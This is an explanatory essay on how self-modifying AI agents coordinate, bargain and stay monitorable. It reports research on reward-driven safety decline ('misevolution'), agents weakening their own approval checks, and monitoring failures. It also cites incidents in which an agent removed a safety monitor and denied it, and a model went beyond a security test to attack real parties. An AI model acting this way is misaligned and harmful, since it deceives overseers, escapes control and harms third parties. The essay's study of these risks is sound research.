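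According to a passage of OpenAI's Model Spec quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that only follows instructions literally is of little use in cases nobody anticipated, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model should therefore raise things the user may have overlooked and let the user decide. For example, it might suggest that someone will regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision. This resembles an assistance game, except that the model is told to leave the decision with the user even when it is confident.

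Some of the new rules are directly relevant to self-modification. Mowshowitz reports that under them, models should support oversight, correction and shutdown, and should point out any evidence of their own misalignment. They also shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden task. On a natural reading, this would forbid an agent from building a successor without its restrictions. But the rule works only if training has made the agent follow it, and OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin notes that a week before the update, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

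The Spec is still closed by Spizzirri's standard. OpenAI revises it and has asked the public where they disagree with it, but between versions the agent is held to the company's text. This helps partners, who can read the current version and know that the agent isn't supposed to rewrite it. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec quite similar to the old one, still based on rules and less concerned with character than Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so a model learns little from them about hard cases in which the values conflict.

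The Spec mainly governs how one model treats the people it works for, while Trivedi and colleagues are most concerned about everyone else. Mowshowitz reports that users can now explicitly override the rule about controlling and communicating side effects, which seems to be a change in the wrong direction. A user might therefore be able to tell a booking agent to ignore the trouble its extra reservations cause other diners, unless a firmer rule forbids it.

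## Coordinating with humans in unfamiliar situations

A booking agent with good values and every reason to cooperate may still not know what to do in a new situation. It could face a new partner, such as a restaurant owner it has never dealt with, or a new task, such as arranging a wedding for a user who has only asked it to book dinners. The game itself could also change. Restaurants could start charging deposits, which changes the payoffs, or a third booking agent could arrive, which adds a player. With a new partner or task, everyone may still want the same result and only need to work out how to reach it together, but a change in the payoffs or players can leave them wanting different results.

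An agent that modifies itself also becomes a new partner to the people who learned to work with its earlier version.

### Private conventions

Developers often train cooperative agents through self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple game to show how this can fail with unfamiliar partners. Two players each pick one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. But which of the nine they settle on is arbitrary, so two agents that trained separately match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They would score 0.9 every time if both picked the tenth lever, which each could single out because its value is different.

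Self-play doesn't correct this by itself. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that once two copies have found an arrangement that works, neither gains by trying another, so they never encounter a partner that does things differently. In competitive games, by contrast, the agents keep exploiting each other's weaknesses and so meet a wide range of strategies.

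Hu and colleagues measured how much worse agents play with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. They used a leading self-play method to train twelve agents, which differed only in network design and random starting point. The agents averaged 24.0 out of 25 when playing with themselves and 2.5 when playing with one another. In one pair, an agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

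These agents had the same goal and were all very good at the game. If a developer retrained one of them from scratch, the successor could be just as skilled but useless to a partner who had learned the old signals.

### Zero-shot coordination

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of building agents that can cooperate with partners they have never met. In the original version, several designers agree only on a training algorithm, then train their agents separately. Researchers compare an agent's self-play score with its cross-play score, which it earns with separately trained partners.

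Hu and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Other-Play. It looks for the policy π that maximises

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where J is the pair's expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ randomly relabels things that the rules treat alike. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers, so an agent that picks one of them expects only 1/9. The shuffling doesn't affect the 0.9 lever, so the agent learns to choose it. In Hanabi, φ shuffles the colours, and a private code based on particular colours stops working during training. Other-Play raised the cross-play score from 2.5 to 15.3. With extra training in judging which cards were playable, it reached 22.1.

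To test whether this helped people, Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order and without being told anything about either. People scored an average of 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45 percent of games with the Other-Play agent and 85 percent with the self-play agent. The test was small, but both agents played with the same decks, and the Other-Play agent scored higher in 15 of the 20 comparisons and tied in two.

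Separately built agents will also differ in their code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained 176 Other-Play agents using 22 variants of the software and kept the 11 variants that produced competent players. In the cooperative game Yokai, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from other variants. So an agent might still coordinate with its partners after changing many details of its training, as long as it kept the same algorithm.

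However, people haven't agreed to any algorithm, and they have their own conventions. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes an experiment in which two AI agents and a group of human experts, who each had more than 500 hours of Hanabi experience, played the game with a range of strangers. Both AI agents outscored the experts overall. With expert partners, however, the human experts seemed to do clearly better than the AI agents, though there were few games of each kind.

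Other-Play also requires designers to list in advance what the rules treat as interchangeable, which would be hard outside a card game. Humans often coordinate on something that catches everyone's attention, like two friends who get separated in a city and both go to its best-known landmark. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) reports that training agents to direct their attention to the same prominent objects improved coordination with unknown partners. A convention based on something both sides can see is probably also easier for people to guess.

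### New partners in new places

Another approach is to train an agent with many different partners. This helps it work with new partners, but Jha and colleagues found that the agent can still fail completely in a slightly different setting. They tested agents in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score by delivering soups. Agents trained in a single kitchen, including some trained with varied partners, scored zero in all 100 new kitchens.

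Jha and colleagues instead trained each agent only with itself, but in a huge variety of kitchens. Their program can generate about 10¹⁷ layouts, and they excluded the five standard ones from training to use as tests. Even in those five kitchens, the resulting agents worked better with unfamiliar AI partners than agents that had trained there. A habit like "always go clockwise" often fails across so many kitchens, so the agents had to learn more general skills, such as keeping out of a partner's way.

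They then tested the agents with 80 people, 40 in each of the two hardest standard kitchens. Each person played short games with several agents in random order and rated them. The agents trained in many kitchens scored higher with people than those trained with many partners, but lower than E3T, which had trained in the test kitchens with a partly random partner. People still preferred the agents trained in many kitchens, which collided with them least and got the best ratings for adapting to them. Scores alone can miss this difference, because a team can score well even when the person does all the adapting.

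Extra training in one kitchen improved an agent's cross-play there but worsened it in new ones. A self-modifying agent that specialised in its current work might similarly become a worse partner elsewhere.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that variety in kitchens alone isn't enough. In a simpler game, two agents score when they both go to the same one of two locations. Agents trained by Jha and colleagues' method coped with new locations but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained by Zhang and colleagues' method, which has two stages. First, several agents train separately in many environments and develop different conventions. Then a new agent trains with all of them, including their early, less skilled versions, and also learns to predict what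 will happen next, which requires it to anticipate its partner.

In Overcooked, 73 people played one game each with the new agent and five other agents. They scored significantly more with the new agent and found it more adaptable and less frustrating. It also adjusted to its partner's skill. With a well-trained AI partner, it dropped an onion in the nearest pot and relied on the partner to add the next one. With a weaker partner, it went to a pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup got cooked.

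*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee et al., 2026) gets a similar variety without building new environments, by blocking off some of a game's possible states during training. This exposes agents to a wide range of imperfect partners. The agents also coordinated well with people.

These results are encouraging about coordination with new partners, but the new tasks were quite similar to the old ones. A new kitchen has different walls and counters, but the rules are the same and both cooks still want to deliver soup.

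### When the parties want different outcomes

In the game of Chicken, the players have to coordinate but disagree about how. Suppose a person and an AI agent want the same table at a new restaurant. Each can dare, by insisting on it, or swerve, by offering to compromise. If both insist, the restaurant bans them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

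| | Agent dares | Agent swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Person dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Person swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

In two equilibria, one player dares and the other swerves, and each player prefers the one in which it dares. In a third, both choose at random. If a player thinks the other will dare with probability d, daring is worth 5 − 14d and swerving is worth 3 − 2d. These are equal when d is one sixth. If both dare with that probability, each averages about 2.67, and they crash one time in 36.

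Flipping a coin to decide who gets the table would give each player an average of 3 and rule out a crash. But a player who thinks the other has less than a one in seven chance of daring expects more than 3 from daring, and will refuse the coin flip. If both are this confident, both will refuse and dare, and each will get −9. Asking the players what they expect is unreliable, because each gains by claiming to be sure that the other will back down.

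Good training for zero-shot coordination wouldn't solve this. Each player may understand the other perfectly well and still hold out for its preferred equilibrium.

### Safe Pareto improvements

The parties could instead agree on a change that helps both of them however the bargaining goes. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced this idea in 2022 as a "safe Pareto improvement". For example, two countries that would otherwise go to war over a territory could let a lottery decide, with each country's chance of getting the territory equal to its chance of winning the war. They would avoid the destruction of war without having to agree on who deserves the territory.

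Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example based on Chicken. Suppose the agent can also withdraw completely, which gives the person 8 and the agent 0. The agent would never choose this by itself, because swerving always gives it more. But before playing, the two sign a binding agreement. They will play Chicken with tokens that stand for daring and swerving, and the tokens will determine what they really do and who pays whom. The new payoffs are:

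| | Agent's token: dare | Agent's token: swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Person's token: dare | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| Person's token: swerve | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

If at least one token is "swerve", the agent withdraws and the person gives it 3, 4 or 5 of the 8. If both are "dare", they randomly choose between both really daring (with probability 5/12) and both really swerving, for an average payoff of −2 each.

Every payoff v has become 0.5v + 2.5, halfway between its old value and 5. Since every payoff changes by the same rule, the strategic situation hasn't changed. In the random equilibrium, each player still dares one time in six, but now gets an average payoff of about 3.83. A player who was sure of getting 5 still expects 5, so they have no reason to refuse.

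The agreement is designed to keep crashes unpleasant. If it raised the crash payoff to −2 and changed nothing else, the players in the random equilibrium would dare 40 percent of the time and average 2.2, less than before. A safety measure that makes conflict less harmful can make both sides bolder and leave them worse off.

The method relies on several assumptions:

- both parties can make binding commitments before they play, and in this example can also pay each other;
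- neither would ever choose an action that is worse for it whatever the other does;
- they play two games with the same strategic structure in the same way.

A self-modifying agent puts the first of these at risk because it might change itself after signing. The parties also have to choose among the available improvements, and some of these favour one side, so part of the original disagreement can return. In simulations with random games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made improvements much more common but also harder to agree on.

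*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) offers a partial solution for games played by submitting code. Each program has a default way of playing. If the defaults would lead to a wasteful outcome, the programs compare lists of outcomes that would be better for both players and switch to one that appears on both lists. The main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, players never expect to do worse by using programs that guarantee them the lowest payoff they could get in any Pareto-efficient outcome, meaning one where neither player can gain without the other losing. In the first Chicken game above, that minimum is 1 for each player, far better than −9.

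The players must be able to read and verify each other's programs, and each must be certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate or for adding certain outcomes to its list. When two options seem equally good, the players must choose the one that leaves more room for agreement. The theorem guarantees only the minimum, and DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players with conflicting interests may get no more than that.

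The minimum could also affect how people bargain. If both players know that a crash will turn into a payoff of 1 each, daring is never worse than swerving and is sometimes better. Both might then dare every time and get 1 each, instead of the 2.67 they would have averaged without the minimum. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't compare the result with what they would have got if renegotiation had been impossible.

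A special case of the idea protects against threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) considers an agent that cares as much about preventing some substitute harm as about preventing the real one. An extortionist can then threaten the substitute harm and get the same response, and if they carry out the threat, the agent's owner loses little. But the extortionist has to believe that the agent has the substitute goal, and may doubt a goal that the agent could easily delete.

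### What people expect from AI partners

A person playing Chicken needs some idea of what the AI will do. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) studied such expectations in a laboratory experiment with 72 students. Players in groups of three each chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever was closest to two thirds of the group's average won £3, split equally if there was a tie. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, but people usually choose much higher numbers because they don't expect others to reason that far.

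Each student played against two other students and later against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude. The average choice was 29 against students and 23 against the models, and the proportion who chose 0 rose from 4 to 15 percent. Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said they expected the models to work out the equilibrium. Four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize, although players cannot increase the total prize by cooperating.

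They were wrong about the models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, which both chose 50. The mistake didn't hurt them, because any number below 50 would have won. In Chicken, the same expectation could hurt both players. Someone who is at least 90 percent sure that a polite AI will swerve does best by daring, which exploits the AI if it swerves and causes a crash if it doesn't.

The evidence for a difference is modest. Every student played against other students first, so some may have understood the game better by the time they played against the models. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session in which this was most likely, the difference in averages fell to about 4 and was no longer statistically significant. The experiment also dates from April 2024, when people had much less experience with AI.

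### How language models play

Language models don't reliably meet such expectations. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gave models the same Prisoner's Dilemma and Rock-Paper-Scissors experiments that researchers had used with people. Like people, the models cooperated more when they might meet again and changed strategy depending on how the last round went. But they followed these rules more rigidly than people did and responded less to changes in the game. This suggests they may do poorly in new situations, where a rule that used to work may be the wrong one.

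In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents based on Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. In one version, two agents each value the whole resource at 2, receive shares in proportion to their bids, and pay what they bid. In equilibrium, each bids 0.5 and makes a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource but makes 0.9. Either agent could then make 1.2 by raising its own bid to about 0.35, so each has an incentive to defect, much as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

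Agents told to consider only the current round reached the equilibrium. Those told to maximise their total profit over ten rounds, and told how lower bids would help everyone, gradually cut their bids and came close to the best joint result. One agent bid 0.1 while its partner was still bidding 0.2, reasoning that the partner would probably match it. The instructions had also recommended signalling cooperation, matching low bids and punishing high ones, so the result is stronger evidence that the models can carry out a cooperative plan than that they would think of one.

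Their cooperation also depended on what they knew. Agents that weren't told how many rounds to consider behaved erratically. In larger groups, they came close to the best joint result only if they could see what each of the others did, not just the total. They gave less weight to the others' profits as the last round approached.

Both studies use standard textbook games, which a model may know a good deal about from its training data. A new game with no familiar name would be a harder test.

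### Conventions that change faster than people can learn

People need time to learn how to work together. In the Overcooked experiments in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people started without shared strategies and improved gradually from game to game, while human-AI pairs stayed at about the same level throughout. An AI that keeps changing its habits could prevent people from ever improving with practice.

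Suppose a person and an agent each get 3 points per meeting when the person knows the agent's current convention and 1 point when they don't, and the person needs five meetings to learn a new one. If the agent changes its convention every 50 meetings, the person averages 2.8 points per meeting. The average falls to 2 if the agent changes its convention every ten meetings, and to 1 if it does so every five.

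Each change might even be an improvement. If a new convention is worth 3.3 once the person has learned it, it makes up for the lost meetings only if it lasts for at least 39 meetings. An agent that tested it with its own copies, which could all switch at once, would see the gain of 0.3 but not the lost meetings. The agent may also respond to people's efforts to adapt by changing again before they have finished.

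Before releasing a successor, developers could test it with partners who are used to the old version. Tests with people are slow and expensive, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, used a large collection of human Hanabi games to build AI players that imitate people. Tests with such players could show that a successor no longer understood a common human signal, but they would be less useful for predicting how long people would take to learn a new signal.

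When the parties want different things, speed is also a bargaining advantage. In the first Chicken game, an agent that can adopt a new convention in seconds could visibly commit to daring before the person has decided, and get a payoff of 5 to the person's 1. People could protect themselves by insisting that a new convention takes effect only once both sides have accepted it. This rule might not disadvantage the agent much, because it could still use faster conventions with its own copies. But people would have to be able to tell when the agent had broken the rule.

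## What happens when current AI agents modify themselves

Many AI agents already change themselves as they work. Some write notes after each task and read them before the next, and others build tools and keep them for later. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes how a coding agent might start by writing each program in one attempt, then begin testing and repairing its programs, add a store of code templates, and eventually revise its rule for choosing which changes to try. Some models also train on problems they set themselves, which changes their weights. At AI companies, models now help build their successors.

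### AI work on successors

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research and development involves its model Claude, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude led about 26 percent of the work, meaning that it did most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervised (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The share had been under 1 percent in February (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*). By August, Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but it did none of it entirely by itself.

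To get these figures, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude models rated how far AI had automated it. The result therefore depends on Claude's judgement of its own contribution. The jump from 1 to 26 percent may also exaggerate the underlying change, because many tasks could have been just short of the line between AI collaborating on a task and leading it.

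METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's research for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Its main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to help from AI. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

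The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily settle the question. In a companion review of Anthropic's August risk report (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

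These figures measure how quickly successors are becoming more capable and how much AI contributes to their development, but not whether a successor treats its partners as well as the previous version did.

### Experiments on each part of an agent

Shao and colleagues tested whether agents become less safe when they change their own model, memory, tools or workflow. They call such a decline "misevolution".

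Shao and colleagues studied systems that update their own model by training it on data they generate themselves. In one of these, Absolute-Zero, a single model alternates between setting coding problems and solving them. All the models they tested this way became less safe, even though the data contained nothing openly harmful. When they repeated the training and measured safety every ten steps, they found a gradual decline over 200 steps. Another agent, which operates a computer and trains on its own recent failures, started to carry out harmful instructions it had previously refused and to click on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

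In a test of memory, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on software problems for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it learned. Before this, it refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code. With its notes available, it refused only 54.4 percent, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. The model's weights did not change, so deleting the notes should restore the original behaviour.

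In a second memory experiment, researchers gave seven leading models records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, including the feedback each action had received. The models often repeated actions that had earned good feedback, even when doing so would harm the user or someone else with a stake in the outcome. One medical agent reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. On average, the models made such harmful choices in 71.8 percent of cases with the records and in none without them. The researchers wrote the 40 cases by hand, so the percentage measures how badly models handle misleading memories but not how often such memories arise.

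In a simulation, the customer-service agent behaved safely for more than 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. By round 60, its safety had collapsed. A partner who had watched the first 50 rounds would have had little warning.

To test how agents create and use tools, Shao and colleagues gave them pairs of similar tasks. In the first, an agent might write a tool to unpack an ordinary archive of files. In the second, it had to unpack an archive that could contain a malicious file path. Across 25 such pairs and eight models, agents acted unsafely 65.5 percent of the time on average. Rates ranged from 56 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76 percent for GPT-4o, although the paper's introduction gives a figure of over 76 percent. In nearly half of the unsafe cases, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks.

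Agents were even worse at judging external tools. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.3 percent of the time. When told to assess each project's safety first, it refused 69 percent of the time, so it had some ability to spot the danger but rarely used it without being told to.

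The workflow experiment started with an agent that answered each coding problem in one step. An automatic search over 20 rounds found that the agent did better when it made three independent attempts and combined them. But the step that combined the attempts tended to choose the most detailed answer, so if asked to write malicious software, the agent could choose a working program over a harmless imitation.

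The table shows the effects of the memory and workflow changes, and how much it helped to add a simple written instruction, either to treat memories as references rather than rules or to consider safety when combining answers.

| What the researchers measured | Before the change | After it | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refusals of harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
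| Memory: successful harmful coding requests | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory: harmful choices that past feedback favoured | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow: refusals of harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: successful harmful coding requests | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The instructions reversed between about 20 and 38 percent of the damage. Extra safety training for a self-trained model did little better, raising its rate of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, which was still below its rate before self-training. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely on past experience without questioning it, and the partial success of the memory instruction fits this explanation.

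The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones. But safety fell when agents changed any of three quite different parts of themselves, and experiments on the fourth part, their tools, found serious failures. None of the changes required an agent to want to become less safe. They resemble what EleutherAI calls leakage, where a harmful tendency enters a successor by mistake, more than a calculated decision to defect.

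### Different results from the same agent

Self-modification can also make an agent less predictable. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li et al., 2026) retested two methods that let agents learn from written notes. Agent Workflow Memory records the steps that led to success. ReasoningBank draws more general lessons from both successes and failures, and retrieves those that seem relevant to a new task. The agents did web-based tasks such as shopping, managing software projects and handling customer records, and the researchers ran each experiment three times.

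Results varied between runs even without any memory, and adding notes increased the variation in 17 of 24 comparisons. Variation increased in 10 of 12 comparisons with ReasoningBank and in 7 of 12 with Agent Workflow Memory, though the latter could easily be chance. On one set of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 percentage points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Small differences can build up because an early success or failure affects the agent's notes, which affect later tasks and the notes it writes about them.

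The order of the tasks mattered too. On WebArena, a set of 812 web-browsing tasks, an agent without memory completed 54.8 percent. Adding ReasoningBank's memory raised that by 1.5 points when the tasks came in their usual order, a gain small enough to be chance. When the tasks came in a random order, it made the agent 4.5 points worse. The usual order starts with easy tasks, and the agent may need early successes to write useful notes. People who use an agent at work won't arrange their requests from easy to hard.

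Ye and colleagues read the notes and found advice that sounded sensible but couldn't work. For example, agents that could only use a web browser kept advising themselves to send commands directly to a website's software. The model that wrote the notes lacked information about this restriction. Giving it a clearer description of the environment, feedback, and detailed success criteria recovered 31 percent of the performance lost in random orders, so something else must explain the rest.

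Two copies of an agent can start out identical and do the same tasks but end up with different notes, so a partner's experience with one copy may be a poor guide to another. A program like CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, would then defect against the other copy if the notes counted as part of its code.

### Limits on reliable learning

An agent that keeps changing what it can learn may lose any guarantee that it learns correctly. Suppose it has to predict from past examples whether new partners will honour a deal, and it searches a set of possible rules for one that fits those examples. A larger set is more likely to contain a rule that fits, but that rule is also more likely to fit only by coincidence.

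Learning theorists measure the capacity of such a set of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which some rule in the set matches each possible combination of answers. If each partner is a point on a line and the rules are polynomial curves of degree d, the VC dimension is d + 1. An agent with 20 examples and curves of degree 19 can therefore match any answers, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that its rule will be right about the next partner.

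Wang and colleagues use a similar example of an agent that raises the degree whenever this improves its own measure of success. With no upper limit on the degree, the agent's capacity can grow forever. They prove that reliable learning remains possible if and only if the set of all rules the agent might reach has finite VC dimension. Learning is reliable here if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough, whatever process generates them.

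Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because an agent that can choose among enough sets of rules can fit any data, even if each set contains only one rule and so has a VC dimension of zero.

Wang and colleagues propose that an agent accept a change to itself only if it passes two checks. The first requires a clear improvement on validation data, meaning examples the agent didn't train on:

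new validation error ≤ old validation error − (2ε + τ)

Here ε is the largest likely difference between a validation result and the true error rate, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting. The second check requires the new version's rules to come from a family whose capacity is at most K, a limit set before anyone looks at the validation data. The two checks depend on each other because ε is roughly proportional to √(K/n), where n is the number of validation examples. Without a limit on capacity, no amount of validation data would make ε small.

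For example, if ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1, measured error has to fall by at least 5 points. A change that lowers it from 20 to 15 percent passes. The old version's true error is at least 18 percent and the new version's is at most 17, so true error falls by at least 1 point. This requirement also limits how many times the agent can change. If its true error starts at 20 percent and the best rule in the family has an error of 5 percent, it can make at most 15 accepted changes.

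The checks protect learning only if the agent can't weaken them. An agent that can edit its own approval rule may have an incentive to raise the limit, because extra capacity would improve its score. Wang and colleagues suggest making the rule unchangeable, having someone else enforce it, or requiring every change to the rule to preserve the limit. They don't claim to have solved the problem, which is similar to the one studied in research on tiling.

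The theorem is a worst-case result, so an agent that loses the guarantee may still learn well. Large neural networks often predict accurately even though their capacity is too large for bounds like this to be useful. The theorem also assumes that the examples come independently from a fixed source, but partners change their behaviour in response to the agent. Finally, the first check is useful only if it measures the right error. If a company measured success by customer ratings, the agent that learned to give unnecessary refunds could pass both checks.

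### Changes in goals

The refund agent may have kept its original goal and formed a mistaken belief about how to achieve it, or it may have come to pursue high ratings for their own sake. Its behaviour could look the same in either case. The difference matters to partners because better information would correct a mistaken belief but might not change a new goal.

Goals could change more easily in agents that keep learning after release (continual learning). Before release, developers can choose training tasks that encourage good behaviour, but afterwards the agent learns from whatever work people give it. Like a salesperson, an agent that earns approval for closing sales might gradually become more manipulative.

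An agent could also change its goals by thinking about them and saving its conclusions. Suppose a booking agent has separate rules about honesty, cancellations and fair treatment of restaurants. It might decide that all of these rules exist to keep its users happy, and then ignore any that don't serve that purpose. Its goals would be simpler and more consistent, but restaurants would lose the protection they relied on. If many copies shared one memory, one copy's conclusion could spread to the rest.

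Tests before release would become less informative about such agents, because developers can't easily reproduce months of experience in advance. The problem is worse the more the agent can change from the version they tested. Notes of limited length allow less change than unrestricted weight updates, and people can read and delete the notes.

Memory also helps agents cooperate. An agent that forgets every meeting can't punish a past defection or build a relationship with a partner, and may not know that it made a promise. Removing an agent's memory would prevent some harmful changes, but it would also make repeated cooperation much harder.

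### What the experiments imply for cooperation

Shao and colleagues mainly measured refusals and unsafe actions, and Ye and colleagues measured success at tasks, so neither study gives direct evidence about how agents behave in games. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, agents did rewrite their programs between rounds of a game, but to play that game better. Those experiments therefore don't show how months of unrelated work would affect an agent's willingness to cooperate.

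An agent that refuses fewer requests may be too cooperative with the person making them, to the detriment of others, rather than less cooperative. The refund agent pleases customers by giving away its employer's money, and customers who noticed could exploit it. An agent that had changed in this way might even cooperate more often in a Prisoner's Dilemma, including with partners who always defect.

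Feedback could also teach an agent to defect when cooperation would serve it better. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a discount factor δ of 0.9, a partner who plays grim trigger, and a detection probability q of 0.3, cooperating is worth 30 to the agent, while defecting until the partner notices is worth only about 20.8. An agent that understood this would cooperate. But if it defects once by mistake, there is a 70 percent chance that the partner won't notice, and the agent's notes will then show that defecting earned 5 when cooperating had earned 3. If the agent treats that memory as a rule, it will keep defecting until the partner notices and stops cooperating for good, even though both sides had good reason to continue.

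The order of early meetings could matter in a similar way. In the stag hunt, an agent should hunt stag only if it thinks its partner is more than 75 percent likely to do the same. If two of its first four partners hunt hare, it may estimate the chance at 50 percent and switch to hare. Partners who keep notes will record this and become less willing to hunt stag with it, so an unlucky start could leave the whole group in the worse equilibrium.

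Researchers could test these possibilities by having an agent play games with the same partners before and after a long period of ordinary work. They would need several runs with the tasks in different orders, because one run could mislead them. Comparing the agent with a copy that did the same work without changing itself would help separate the effects of self-modification from chance. Some games should make defection profitable and hard to notice, to catch agents that cooperate only when watched. Some partners should be people who are used to the earlier version of the agent.

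## Monitoring agents that change themselves

An agent may change itself again after passing a test, so people who depend on it also need to monitor it while it works. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well we can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. With a self-modifying agent, we also need to know what it has changed in itself.

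| What people monitor | What they can learn | How self-modification can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, such as messages, payments and commands | What the agent did | The record describes earlier versions, and a new tool may act in ways the monitor doesn't recognise |
| Written reasoning | What the agent planned, and why | A retrained model may do more of its thinking without writing it down |
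| Activity inside the neural network | What the model has worked out but not written | A tool trained to read one version may misread the next |
| Self-edits | What will be different, before the change takes effect | An edit can alter the software that records or evaluates edits |

### What agents do and what they say

Partners care most about an agent's actions, but actions are hard to interpret by themselves. A booking agent that reserves five tables may be cheating, or it may have five groups to seat. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, reports that in tests, monitors that could read an agent's written reasoning did better than monitors that saw only its actions.

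People can't read all of this material themselves. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that other AI models are now the main oversight of agents that companies use internally, and that companies often build these monitors from their own internal models. A fault passed from one generation of models to the next could then affect both the agent and its monitor. The paper proposes that independent evaluators work inside a company and test six claims about its monitoring, including that monitors cover every place where agents work and that the monitors are trustworthy. So far there is only an announced pilot with OpenAI.

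An incident in July 2026 suggests that an agent's account of what it would do may be a poor guide to its behaviour, though asking for one would take much less effort. UK AISI was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on a security challenge in a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project, though no harm resulted.

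In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and questioned the model about it. The model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real person with no part in the test didn't make attacks rarer. While it worked, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. Other companies' models showed similar problems, though less prominently.

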